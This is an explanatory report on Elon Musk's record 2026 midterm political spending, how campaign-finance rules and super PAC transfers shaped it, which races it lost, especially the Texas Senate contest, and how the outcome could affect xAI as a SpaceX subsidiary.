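# Elon Musk's 2026 midterm spending and its consequences for xAI

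## Background: Musk, xAI and the rules on political money

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, gave about half a billion dollars to Republican causes in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. No donor had ever spent more in a single election cycle. Democrats still won both houses of Congress and swept the statewide offices in Texas, where most of Musk's companies have their headquarters. The elections came halfway through the second term of President Donald Trump, and Musk had been the biggest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign.

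Musk also controls xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX depends heavily on US government contracts. From January, Democrats will run the congressional committees that can demand documents and testimony from companies, and they will have a larger say in what federal agencies may buy. They will also hold the governor's office in Texas, where SpaceX is reportedly looking for data-centre sites. How much these changes can affect xAI depends on how it fits into SpaceX's corporate structure.

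### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Grok is the name of both its family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them, which people use through its own app and through X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI took over X in March 2025. A year later, Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users, by the company's own count in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering. xAI trains its models at large computing sites called Colossus and sells a version of Grok to government customers as xAI Gov. Since the takeover, some official documents have used the name SpaceXAI.

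The contract for that takeover, SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), is dated 31 January 2026, and the deal took effect on 2 February. Investors in xAI were to receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). (SpaceX split its stock five for one in May, so each xAI share now corresponds to about 0.72 of a SpaceX share.) The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On those figures, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies, so the valuations did not come from arm's-length bargaining, and SpaceX accounts for the merger as a transaction between entities under common control.

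SpaceX went public four months later. It priced its shares at $135 on 11 June (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), and trading began the next day on the Nasdaq under the ticker SPCX. The sale raised about $75 billion, then the largest initial public offering in history. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the shares closed the first day at $160.95, up 19%, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Investors cannot buy shares in xAI alone, so anyone who wants a stake in Grok must also invest in SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

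SpaceX says it merged with xAI because the two businesses need each other. It plans to put solar-powered data centres into orbit, and says its rockets can launch them and its Starlink satellite network can connect them. It hopes to start launching them as early as 2028. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI less favourably, as a company with billions of dollars in debt, little revenue and well-funded rivals, which got much of its income from Musk's other businesses. Both accounts can be true, but the orbital plan is years off and xAI needed cash immediately.

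The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz broke down SpaceX's 2025 accounts, which the company restated to include xAI and X, by line of business. Starlink brought in 61% of revenue and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Space launches brought in 22% and lost $657 million, mostly because of spending on the new Starship rocket. The AI segment, which includes advertising and subscriptions on X, brought in 17% and lost $6.4 billion. Overall, SpaceX lost about $2.6 billion from operations on revenue of $18.7 billion. Without the AI segment, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $3.7 billion. SpaceX lost another $1.9 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026.

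A threat to SpaceX is therefore a threat to xAI, mainly because xAI depends on SpaceX's money. Starlink and the launch business could continue without Grok, but Grok could probably not sustain its present rate of spending for long without them unless outside investors or lenders filled the gap. If SpaceX lost a large government contract, xAI would have less to spend on chips and electricity, even if the decision had nothing to do with Grok. SpaceX also needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission, and its prospectus lists delays at either agency as a risk to the whole business. Trump's appointees lead both agencies, so Democrats do not control those decisions.

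xAI's legal problems can also affect SpaceX, its parent company. SpaceX told investors that regulators and law enforcement in the United States and abroad were looking into allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and sexualised images of children. It said it could lose access to some markets as a result, as had happened before. However, the two companies are less closely tied legally than financially. xAI still exists as a subsidiary, and a penalty against a subsidiary does not automatically bind its parent. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that when an earlier version of the warning came to light in April, it was unclear whether a regulator could shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI.

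Shareholders who dislike the arrangement, or Musk's politics, can do little except sell. SpaceX has two classes of stock, and Musk mostly holds the one with ten votes a share. According to the prospectus, he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, enough to choose the whole board. A proposed merger with Tesla would tie that company's fortunes to SpaceX's as well.

### The rules on political money

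US federal law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate but not how much the donor may spend independently. The distinction goes back to the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*, which upheld limits on contributions as a guard against corruption and struck down limits on independent spending as a restriction on speech. In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, or usually $7,000 in total, because the primary and the general election count separately. That is very little for someone of Musk's wealth, and almost all of his federal giving went by other routes.

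The main vehicle is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. Two court decisions in 2010 made it possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to make unlimited independent expenditures, which pay for messages that openly urge a vote for or against a named candidate and are not coordinated with a candidate or party. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither do gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no ground for limiting them.

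Critics think the premise is wrong because politicians know who paid for the advertisements. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the campaign group Public Citizen, made a version of this argument about Musk in Fortune's *Musk is a majority-maker, and he won’t let Congress forget it* (2025). Holman argued that Musk did not have to give a member of Congress anything, because the threat to pay for a rival in the next primary could be enough.

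The requirement that super PACs operate independently of campaigns is also weaker than it used to be. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces these rules, advised a Democratic-leaning group in Texas that door-to-door canvassing did not fall under its restrictions on coordinated communications. Since that opinion, super PACs have been able to plan canvassing with campaigns, though they still may not plan television advertisements with them. This matters for Musk because his own super PAC, America PAC, pays mainly for canvassing, mail and voter turnout. The Senate Leadership Fund, the other large recipient of his money, is the main super PAC supporting Republican candidates for the US Senate. Super PACs may also pass money to one another without limit, so the committee that receives a donation is often not the one that spends it.

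Super PACs must name their donors, but many politically active nonprofits generally don't have to, so long as politics is not their primary purpose. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the nonprofit's name but usually nothing about the people behind it. The practice is common in both parties. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists two such nonprofits among the cycle's largest donors: One Nation, a sister organisation of the Senate Leadership Fund, gave $137.9 million, and Majority Forward, its Democratic counterpart, gave $104 million. Musk also controls a nonprofit, United States of America Inc., and the tally Mesa used counts its money as his.

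Federal contractors may not give to federal candidates, parties or super PACs, so SpaceX could not have paid for any of this itself. A contractor's executives and shareholders may still give their own money. Federal limits apply only to federal races, and Texas sets no cap on what a person may give to a candidate for governor, which allowed Musk to give millions directly to Governor Greg Abbott's re-election campaign.

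The FEC's filing calendar determined what the public knew about Musk's giving and when. The last three reports of the cycle for super PACs on the quarterly schedule were as follows.

| Report | Covers gifts up to | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 30 September | 15 October |
| Pre-election | 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-election | 23 November | 3 December |

Donations that super PACs received after 14 October therefore did not become public until a month after the vote. In the last weeks of the campaign, super PACs had to report independent expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, so voters could look up which committee had paid for an advertisement but not who had just given that committee money. Counts of Musk's giving from election week stop at 14 October for this reason. The reports filed in early December added $41 million from the final days of the campaign, according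 to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Gifts to groups that do not report to the FEC may never become public.

### Musk's political course, 2024 to 2026

Musk became a major political donor in 2024, when he founded America PAC. He spent about $290 million on that year's election, according to 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026). America PAC alone spent more than $260 million to help elect Trump. The PAC said it knocked on more than 10 million doors, Axios reported in *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026).

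Musk spent much less on the campaign for the House of Representatives. In the last six weeks, a committee under his control spent $19.2 million on 18 Republicans in very close races, and ten of them won. That is about what one would expect by chance in such races, so it is thin evidence that his money helped, and nobody can say how many of the ten would have lost without him. Because Republicans held the House by only a few seats, Fortune still gave Musk part of the credit for the majority, and he kept that reputation. Some of the winners took seats on committees that oversee space, AI and social media. Musk announced that America PAC would "keep grinding" until the midterms, although such groups usually become inactive after an election.

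He then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's operation for cutting federal spending, for four months in early 2025. He served as a part-time "special government employee", and federal law bars people in that position from taking part in official matters that affect their own financial interests. NPR's *Elon Musk will face scrutiny from Democrats after midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats most want to ask him whether he followed that rule while his companies held large federal contracts.

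Musk's first big electoral failure came during those months. In April 2025 Wisconsin voted on a state Supreme Court seat that would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the majority. Musk spent large sums backing the conservative, Brad Schimel, and visited the state to support him. Schimel lost by a clear margin. In May, Musk said of his political spending, "I'm going to do a lot less in the future." Press accounts have often quoted that line as a broken promise, but he also said he would spend again if he saw a reason to.

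For a while he seemed to mean it. After leaving DOGE he fell out with Trump over the cost of the "big, beautiful bill", the president's main tax and spending law. He talked of starting a third party to work against the Republicans, but nothing came of it. The two men gradually made up, and by the end of 2025 he was giving to Republicans again. In January 2026 he put $10 million into a super PAC for Nate Morris, who was running for the Senate in Kentucky. Morris later dropped out to take a job in the Trump administration, and another Republican, Andy Barr, won the nomination and the seat.

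Musk returned fully to politics in July 2026, when he revived America PAC. It was to handle turnout, especially among conservatives who tend to skip elections without a presidential race, so that other Republican groups could spend their money on television. The *New York Times* reported that he had authorised $100 million to $120 million for fieldwork in at least eight states. *Elon Musk Plans at Least $100 Million in Midterm Spending* (Goddard, 2026) quoted the story with some amusement, since Musk had recently admitted to getting "carried away" with politics. According to Axios, Republican committees already had a financial lead of more than $300 million over their Democratic counterparts, not counting another $400 million in Trump's own super PAC. But the economy and a war with Iran had pulled down Trump's approval ratings, and Republicans were at risk of losing the House and perhaps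 even the Senate. By mid-October Musk had given more than $276 million since July alone, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026).

### The result of the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, according to a 4 December report (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December. Democrats made their most recent gain, in southern Minnesota, by 317 votes after a recount. They will have a 56 to 44 Senate majority. They took nine Senate seats from Republicans, and had not taken that many in a midterm since 1958 (Newsday 2026, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). The nine, as listed after the final call, are Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South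 Carolina and Texas (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to become speaker of the House (Curran 2026, *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*).

A simple majority is enough to run committees and issue subpoenas, but overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. The new Congress starts work on 3 January 2027, according to Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026). Until then, Republicans keep the committee chairs, and Democrats can only ask Musk or his companies for documents.

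## How much Musk spent and where the money went

Musk gave about $515 million to Republican candidates and groups in the 2026 cycle and got about $20 million of it back after the election, so his net spending was about $495 million. Press reports have also given totals of $446 million, $474 million and $486 million. All of these can be right because the counts use different records and end on different dates.

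### Why the published totals differ

The lowest figure comes from FEC filings alone. Mesa put Musk's giving at $445.6 million through 14 October, the last day super PACs had to cover in their pre-election reports. The Guardian counted $445.77 million and the Washington Post rounded its own figure to $446 million, according to EconoTimes' *Musk's $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (2026). Some accounts date this number 29 October, when the data were available, but it covers gifts only through 14 October.

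Theodore Schleifer of the *New York Times* put Musk's spending at $474 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, explains that Schleifer added state records and filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to the FEC data, and counted everything disclosed since 1 January 2025. The added records cover money that isn't reported to the FEC, because state campaigns report to their states, and national groups that work on state elections, such as the Republican Governors Association, report to the IRS.

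The two counts differ by about $28 million, and the known gifts outside the FEC's records add up to almost exactly that, though the figures are rounded. Musk gave roughly $16 million to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin, and another $12 million to the party's national associations of governors ($10 million) and attorneys general ($2 million). *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) also reports a multimillion-dollar gift to Vivek Ramaswamy's campaign for governor of Ohio. Including it would push the total above the $28 million difference, unless the money went through a federal committee and is therefore already in the FEC's records.

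The filings of 3 December completed the total. CNBC found $40.9 million in late gifts, according to Porter (2026) in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*. Of this, $37.8 million went to America PAC in two payments, and $3.1 million was in kind, meaning goods or services instead of cash. Adding the $40.9 million to $474 million gives $514.9 million, which CNBC rounds to $515 million. Bloomberg's total of $486 million, quoted by Political Wire, equals the FEC-only count plus the same late money.

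| Total | Who published it | Records | Federal gifts up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $445.6 million | Newsweek (Mesa) | FEC | 14 October |
| $474 million | New York Times | FEC, IRS and states | 14 October |
| $486 million | Bloomberg | FEC | 23 November |
| $515 million | CNBC | FEC, IRS and states | 23 November |

The late money can be added to the $474 million without double counting, because the *Times* total stopped at 14 October and the December reports start the next day. The amounts also rule out an overlap, since the *Times* counted about $216 million for America PAC and the FEC's summary put individual gifts to the committee at $215.97 million through 14 October. The *Times* figure therefore could not include another $37.8 million.

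14ymedio, citing CNBC, reports that America PAC then refunded $20.3 million, which leaves $494.6 million. Donor rankings usually ignore refunds, so Musk's place in them is based on the total before refunds.

The *Times* total is almost certainly too low because, according to the newspaper, Musk also gave to groups that do not disclose their donors. Nobody has published an estimate of those donations.

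Musk gave most of the money after June. Lake estimates that he had given $90 million or more by the end of that month. He gave another $276 million from July to September, ABC News reported on 12 October, after a spokesman for America PAC confirmed the figure. That leaves up to $108 million for the first two weeks of October, before the $41 million he gave in the final stretch. Forbes had put his fortune above $1 trillion again in early October, and $495 million is about 0.05% of that.

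### Who received it

Three super PACs took $414 million of the $474 million that Musk had given by mid-October.

| Recipient | Amount by 14 October | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Musk's own super PAC: canvassing, mail, turnout and some advertising |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Republican Senate candidates; $158 million went on to Texas |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Republican House candidates |
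| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas |
| Super PAC for Nate Morris | $10 million | Republican Senate primary in Kentucky |
| Republican Governors Association | $10 million | Races for governor |
| MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Trump's super PAC |
| Greg Abbott | $5 million | Re-election as governor of Texas |
| Republican Attorneys General Association | $2 million | Races for state attorney general |
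| Other state efforts in Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin | about $11 million | State candidates and groups |
| Everything else | about $7 million | Includes a group active in Alaska |

The last two rows are subtractions from the *Times*'s totals, assuming the *Times* counted the $5 million for Abbott among the state efforts. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said Musk had given Abbott $5.5 million over the cycle and was the governor's largest donor.

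Musk was still giving to President Trump's main political fund at the low point of their relationship. NOTUS reported that he gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. on 27 June 2025, only weeks after their public quarrel and around the time he was talking about a third party.

Well over two-fifths of the money, about $224 million, went to Texas. The *Times* counted about $212 million behind Paxton, and another $12.3 million went to Texas political groups. Of the $212 million, $158 million passed through the Senate Leadership Fund and $10 million through Lone Star Liberty PAC. The remaining $44 million or so would be America PAC's own spending on the race. The *Guardian* reported that America PAC spent more than $33 million toward electing Paxton and $28 million on content against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. Those two amounts total more than $44 million but may overlap, so they do not necessarily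 contradict the *Times*.

### How $158 million reached Texas television

The Senate Leadership Fund backed the sitting senator, John Cornyn, over Paxton in the Republican primary. It estimated that holding the seat with Paxton would cost $150 million to $200 million, which might have to come out of other states' budgets. Paxton won the nomination anyway, and for months Talarico outspent him on TV and radio ads. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, describe how Musk's money changed that.

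On 9 September, the first day of a Republican convention in Dallas, Musk gave the fund $75 million. The next day, the fund passed $75 million to Texas PAC, a super PAC only a few weeks old. By that weekend, Texas PAC was airing two advertisements, one praising Paxton's work against sex trafficking and the other attacking Talarico. Musk gave the fund another $83 million on 23 September, and it passed the same amount to Texas PAC the next day, according to ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026).

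By mid-October the fund had bought more than $159 million of television, radio and digital advertising through Texas PAC, double what Talarico's own campaign had spent. Musk's two gifts therefore covered nearly all of the advertising. The gifts also fell within the range the fund had said a Paxton candidacy would cost, so it could pay for Texas without taking money from Republicans elsewhere.

It is less clear whether Musk told the fund what to do with the money. EconoTimes points out that the filings do not show that he earmarked it or arranged the transfers. Still, the amounts match to the dollar, and each transfer took one day. Birenbaum and Serrano also quote the fund's side thanking "generous investors who have dedicated money to an affiliate, Texas PAC". That strongly suggests an understanding between donor and fund, though a donor may have one without breaking any rule, since super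 PACs can pass money to each other freely.

Texas voters learned later who was paying because Musk's money went through the Senate Leadership Fund before reaching Texas PAC. In mid-September, viewers could see that Texas PAC had paid for an advertisement and look up how much it was spending, but not where it had got the money. Musk's role became public on 12 October, when the *Times* reported his gifts. The FEC filings followed on 15 October, after the advertisements had been running for about a month and shortly before early voting began in Texas. Readers needed two reports to trace the money, because one listed Musk as a donor to the Senate Leadership Fund and the other listed the fund as the donor to Texas PAC. Anyone who added up both committees' receipts would have counted the $158 million twice.

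A week later, the pre-election reports showed that he had given much more in the first half of October. His last gifts became public only in December.

### The trust and United States of America Inc.

The $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC came from Musk's trust, a legal arrangement that holds assets on someone's behalf, rather than from Musk in his own name. Reporters count such gifts as his, and using the trust did little to hide his involvement.

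United States of America Inc. is registered in Texas as a for-profit corporation, according to its founding certificate, although Mesa calls it a nonprofit. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, set it up on 2 October 2024 with Musk as its only director. These details come from an April complaint to the FEC by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), which advocates stricter enforcement of campaign-finance law.

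United States of America Inc.'s known work is paying people on America PAC's behalf. In 2024 America PAC offered $47 to anyone who got a swing-state voter to sign a petition supporting free speech and gun rights. The signatures gave the committee names and contact details of likely Trump voters, whom it could urge to vote. The company sent the cheques, and America PAC reported more than $81 million of these payments as gifts in kind from the company.

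This arrangement hid who received the money, but not Musk's role. A super PAC's reports must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Because the company made the payments, the super PAC named only the company. In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center argues that United States of America Inc. did nothing except make these payments, so the law required it to register as a political committee and publish its own list of payments. The group is asking the FEC to investigate, and its complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law.

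America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows that the company was still covering the committee's expenses, with $347,996 in petition incentives and $293,452 in administrative fees on 31 March. The committee listed both amounts twice, once under the company's name and once under Musk's, with a note attributing them to him. Its official total of about $1.64 million counts them once and includes $1 million in cash from Musk. Adding up every line would count them twice and give $2.28 million.

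The $3.1 million of late in-kind gifts could also be counted twice by mistake. CNBC and Bloomberg both put the late money at about $41 million, which suggests that they handled it the same way. If both had counted those gifts twice, the error would be about $1.5 million, too little to matter in a total of half a billion dollars.

### What America PAC bought

At the start of 2026 America PAC was almost dormant. It had $275,108 in the bank, and its expenses that winter included $500 database fees, $20,000 for a social media consultant and $30,000 for compliance help. In July Musk's chief political adviser, Chris Young, took charge of the new field programme, which had a reported budget of $100 million to $120 million. Axios reported that the plan included canvassing, mail and digital advertising.

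America PAC first spent money on named candidates in the second half of August, when it put about $800,000 into House and Senate races, according to Martinez's *Elon Musk’s super PAC dumped $800K Into battleground races in August*. More than $700,000 of that went to Senate races, including $247,000 for Paxton, $170,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and $105,000 for Jon Husted in Ohio. Nearly $90,000 went to House races, including a total of $37,500 for three Pennsylvania Republicans. The spending was small compared with the committee's available funds, which The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms with 800000 for Republicans* put at $50 million.

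*Elon Musk contributes at least $445.77 mn to Republican-aligned groups* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that America PAC had worked in 43 congressional races by the end of October, using advertisements, text messages and direct contact with voters. Its largest field campaign was in Texas, where, according to Mesa, the party depended on it to get Republicans to the polls.

The $216 million includes earlier money that must be subtracted to show how far the programme outgrew the July plan. Americans for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group, counted $45.3 million in gifts from billionaires to America PAC in data through 1 March. The committee reported no large gifts in January or February, so this money came from 2025, and the committee had spent practically all of it by the end of that year. That leaves about $171 million for the 2026 campaign up to mid-October.

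Musk gave $76 million of this between July and September, which was well within the plan. He gave another $1.6 million in March, and the remaining $93 million or so must have arrived in the spring or in the first two weeks of October. Lake's figure for his total giving at the end of June leaves little room for large gifts in the spring, so most of the $93 million seems to have come in October, when he gave his super PAC more in two weeks than in the previous three months. Including the late gifts and minus the refund, the 2026 campaign cost him about $190 million, well over 1.5 times the top of the July range.

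Only part of that went to turnout work. The same committee paid for the $28 million of content against Talarico, and no published count separates the cost of canvassers and mail from the cost of advertising. The July budget covered only the field programme, so part of the growth may be advertising, which that budget excluded.

America PAC also seems to have received more than it could use. By 14 October, it had spent about $124 million in 2026 and still had $46.5 million. Musk's last two payments added $37.8 million, and the refund equaled more than half of that. Money for a field operation is hard to spend in the final days of a campaign because it takes time to hire and train canvassers and to deliver mail.

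### How he compares with other donors

Only Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, has ever spent more in a single election cycle, when he paid for his own presidential campaign in 2020. Musk's 2026 spending is nearly 80% above his previous high of about $290 million, in 2024.

The FEC-only figure of $445.6 million is the best one for comparing Musk with other 2026 donors, because the published rankings also use federal filings. The 20 largest donors gave roughly $2 billion in total, more than a fifth of it from Musk. Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, Midwestern industrialists, came second with $150 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116.4 million, and the investor Jeff Yass gave $110.4 million. All of these donors mainly backed Republicans.

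On the Democratic side, George Soros and his son Alexander gave $103.4 million. Bloomberg gave $84.8 million, most of it in the last two months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $41.8 million, including $16.5 million to help Talarico, compared with the $212 million Musk spent backing Paxton. Two nonprofits tied to the Democratic leadership in Congress, Majority Forward and House Majority Forward, gave another $201 million. Musk's federal giving slightly exceeded the combined total from all these donors.

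Several of the biggest donors have money in AI. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million together with his wife Anna. Lake reports that super PACs devoted to AI policy had spent more than $50 million by late July, including $27 million on a single Manhattan congressional race in which groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI opposed each other. None of the main recipients of Musk's disclosed money was an AI policy super PAC. He funded Republican candidates in general, and whatever he hoped to gain for xAI depended on their winning.

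## What happened in the races he paid for

None of the candidates Musk is known to have spent the most on won office. Many of the dozens he backed with much smaller sums did win, so his success rate differs widely depending on whether it is calculated by money spent or by number of candidates. One race in Texas accounts for most of that difference.

### The Senate race in Texas

Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee, was Texas's attorney general and had a history of scandals. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was a 37-year-old state representative from the Austin area, a former teacher and a seminary student who often quoted Scripture. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Talarico appealed to some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton, and that his religion helped him in places where Democrats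 had struggled to reach churchgoers.

Based on past results, Paxton should have won. Trump had carried Texas by double digits in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988. Beto O'Rourke had come closest in decades, losing to Ted Cruz by 2.6 percentage points in 2018. But Talarico led the polling average for months, according to *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026), so he was probably ahead before the first ads paid for with Musk's $158 million aired in mid-September.

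Talarico also raised far more money than Paxton, $64 million to $18 million in the third quarter. A candidate's money buys more advertising than a super PAC's, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rate in the last 60 days before a general election, while super PACs pay whatever the station can charge. Outside groups therefore had to spend much more than $46 million to make up Paxton's shortfall that quarter, and they did. Mesa reports that advertising in the race passed $500 million, with about $239 million of it coming from groups backing Paxton. The advertising that Texas PAC had bought by mid-October, almost all of it with Musk's money, would account for two-thirds of that $239 million. Birenbaum and Guo describe the contest as the most expensive on record apart from presidential races.

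Much of this money paid for attacks on Talarico. One of Texas PAC's first ads said he was for "they/them, not you", reworking a line that Trump's 2024 campaign had used against Kamala Harris. Other ads and mailers from Paxton's allies claimed that Talarico wanted to ban meat and force gender surgery on minors. After a debate clip of Talarico was cut off mid-sentence, Musk's America PAC posted on X about his views on the border. X users attached Community Notes to the posts, adding user-written corrections or context that X shows when enough raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

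Musk formally endorsed Paxton only in October, after paying for most of the television campaign. As early voting began, he claimed on X that Talarico, the Democrat, planned to let migrants in freely and give them all legal status so that his party would have "a permanent majority to end democracy in America." In another post, quoted in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026), he said the "fate of Texas and America is at stake" if voters did not choose Paxton. Paxton kept a low profile late in the race and did not talk about Musk.

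Democrats had said in September that they would make Musk a target in close races nationwide. Talarico's campaign was more careful because many Texas voters still admired Musk as an entrepreneur. Its advertisement was about the risk that he would buy the state. After filings in mid-October showed how much Musk had given, Talarico made the charge himself and more often. He told voters, "This Senate seat doesn't belong to Elon Musk," and wrote on X on 20 October that Musk was trying to buy it. At a rally that month, he compared his campaign to David's fight with Goliath. In the last days of the campaign, he said that Musk wanted Texas's land, water and tax dollars.

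In an interview with MS NOW on 19 October, Talarico said Musk wanted "his very own personal United States senator" and was trying to buy a state park in South Texas, where Musk lives near SpaceX's Starbase site. Public records supported the first accusation, at least as far as the money went, but Talarico had much less to support the second. He gave no evidence of a deal exchanging political support for public land. Governor Greg Abbott said no vote on a sale was imminent, which did not rule out that someone had discussed one.

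Talarico won, and news organisations had called the race by about 10 p.m. in Texas. Radcliffe reported that evening that Talarico had 60% of the vote, but this was a partial count and a poor guide to how badly Paxton lost. The first numbers in Texas come mainly from early voting, and counties were still counting Election Day ballots when Birenbaum and Guo reported Talarico's lead. In a brief concession speech, Paxton congratulated Talarico and promised to pray that he would "do good for Texas and this nation" (Birenbaum, 2026). Musk wrote on X the next day, "guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time."

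### The governor's race in Texas

Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa the same night and conceded (Vasquez, *Texas election results*, 2026). No Democrat had won a statewide election in Texas since 1994 (The Texas Tribune, *Live*, 2026).

Musk's money mattered less to this campaign. Abbott had a $106 million war chest, Fortune reported, so the $5.5 million that Hinojosa's campaign attributed to Musk equaled about 5% of it. Hinojosa still made Musk an issue. A week before the vote, she accused him in a statement of giving Abbott $5 million "to try and buy this election."

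She also asked a court to make the governor's office release all of its messages with Musk, more than 1,000 pages, without redactions. A Travis County judge ruled for her in October, but the state's 15th Court of Appeals put the ruling on hold. Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, called the case a "sham lawsuit." The dispute gave Hinojosa a campaign issue, but it doesn't show what the messages contain.

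### Races outside Texas

Musk's known spending on individual races outside Texas was much smaller, apart from $10 million in Kentucky and a gift of several million dollars in Ohio. The table shows the amounts that published reports link to each candidate. The figures for Maine and the Ohio Senate race cover only August, when America PAC was just starting to spend, so the full amounts are probably higher.

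| Contest | Republican he backed | Known support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Ken Paxton | about $212 million | Lost to James Talarico |
| Kentucky, Senate primary | Nate Morris | $10 million | Dropped out; Andy Barr won the nomination and the seat |
| Texas, governor | Greg Abbott | $5.5 million | Lost to Gina Hinojosa |
| Ohio, governor | Vivek Ramaswamy | several million dollars | Lost |
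| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins | $170,000 in August | Lost |
| Ohio, Senate | Jon Husted | $105,000 in August | Lost |
| Alaska, Senate | Dan Sullivan | a gift to a group active in the state | Lost to Mary Peltola |

Democrats won the Republican-held Senate seats in Maine, Ohio, Iowa and Alaska. Alaska's race took the longest to settle. Mesa's election-night account listed it as uncalled, and later reports confirmed that Peltola had beaten Sullivan. With Collins gone, New England may have no Republicans at all in the next Congress, which has not happened since the 1850s.

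Iowa is missing from the table because Musk's money there is hard to separate from other donors' money. About $10 million of what he gave the Senate Leadership Fund went into its pool for Senate races across the country rather than to Texas. Some of it may have helped pay for ads in Iowa or other states Republicans were defending, but no filing would show which donor's money paid for which ad.

Musk's money is even harder to trace in House races. He gave $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which spends its donors' money wherever it thinks Republicans need it. His own committee's House spending is easier to trace, but it started small. Republicans lost the House majority that the fund was trying to protect.

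In Kentucky, Musk spent $10 million on Morris, who withdrew, but Barr kept the Senate seat for the Republicans. One could reasonably count the race as a loss for Musk, leave it out because Morris withdrew, or call it a partial success because Musk still got the Republican senator he wanted.

### Counting dollars and counting candidates

Musk's losses look much larger when measured by money than by number of candidates. On the morning after the election, *WIRED* reported that more than 99 cents of every traceable dollar he had put into decided races went to a race he lost, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026). The BBC found that 44 of the 106 candidates he backed were defeated, according to Porter, while 62, or 58%, were not.

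Both can be right. Suppose a donor spends $201.8 million on ten candidates, with $200 million going to one and $200,000 to each of the other nine, and six of the nine win. The table shows how the two scores depend on the result of the $200 million race.

| | Expensive candidate loses | Expensive candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who won | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Share of money spent on winners | 0.6% | 99.7% |

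The result of the expensive race determines almost the entire score when it is measured by dollars, but changes it by only ten points when it is measured by candidates. With 106 candidates, the change in the score by candidates would be less than one point. If Paxton had won, the BBC would have counted 43 defeats instead of 44, but *WIRED* could not have written anything like the sentence it published.

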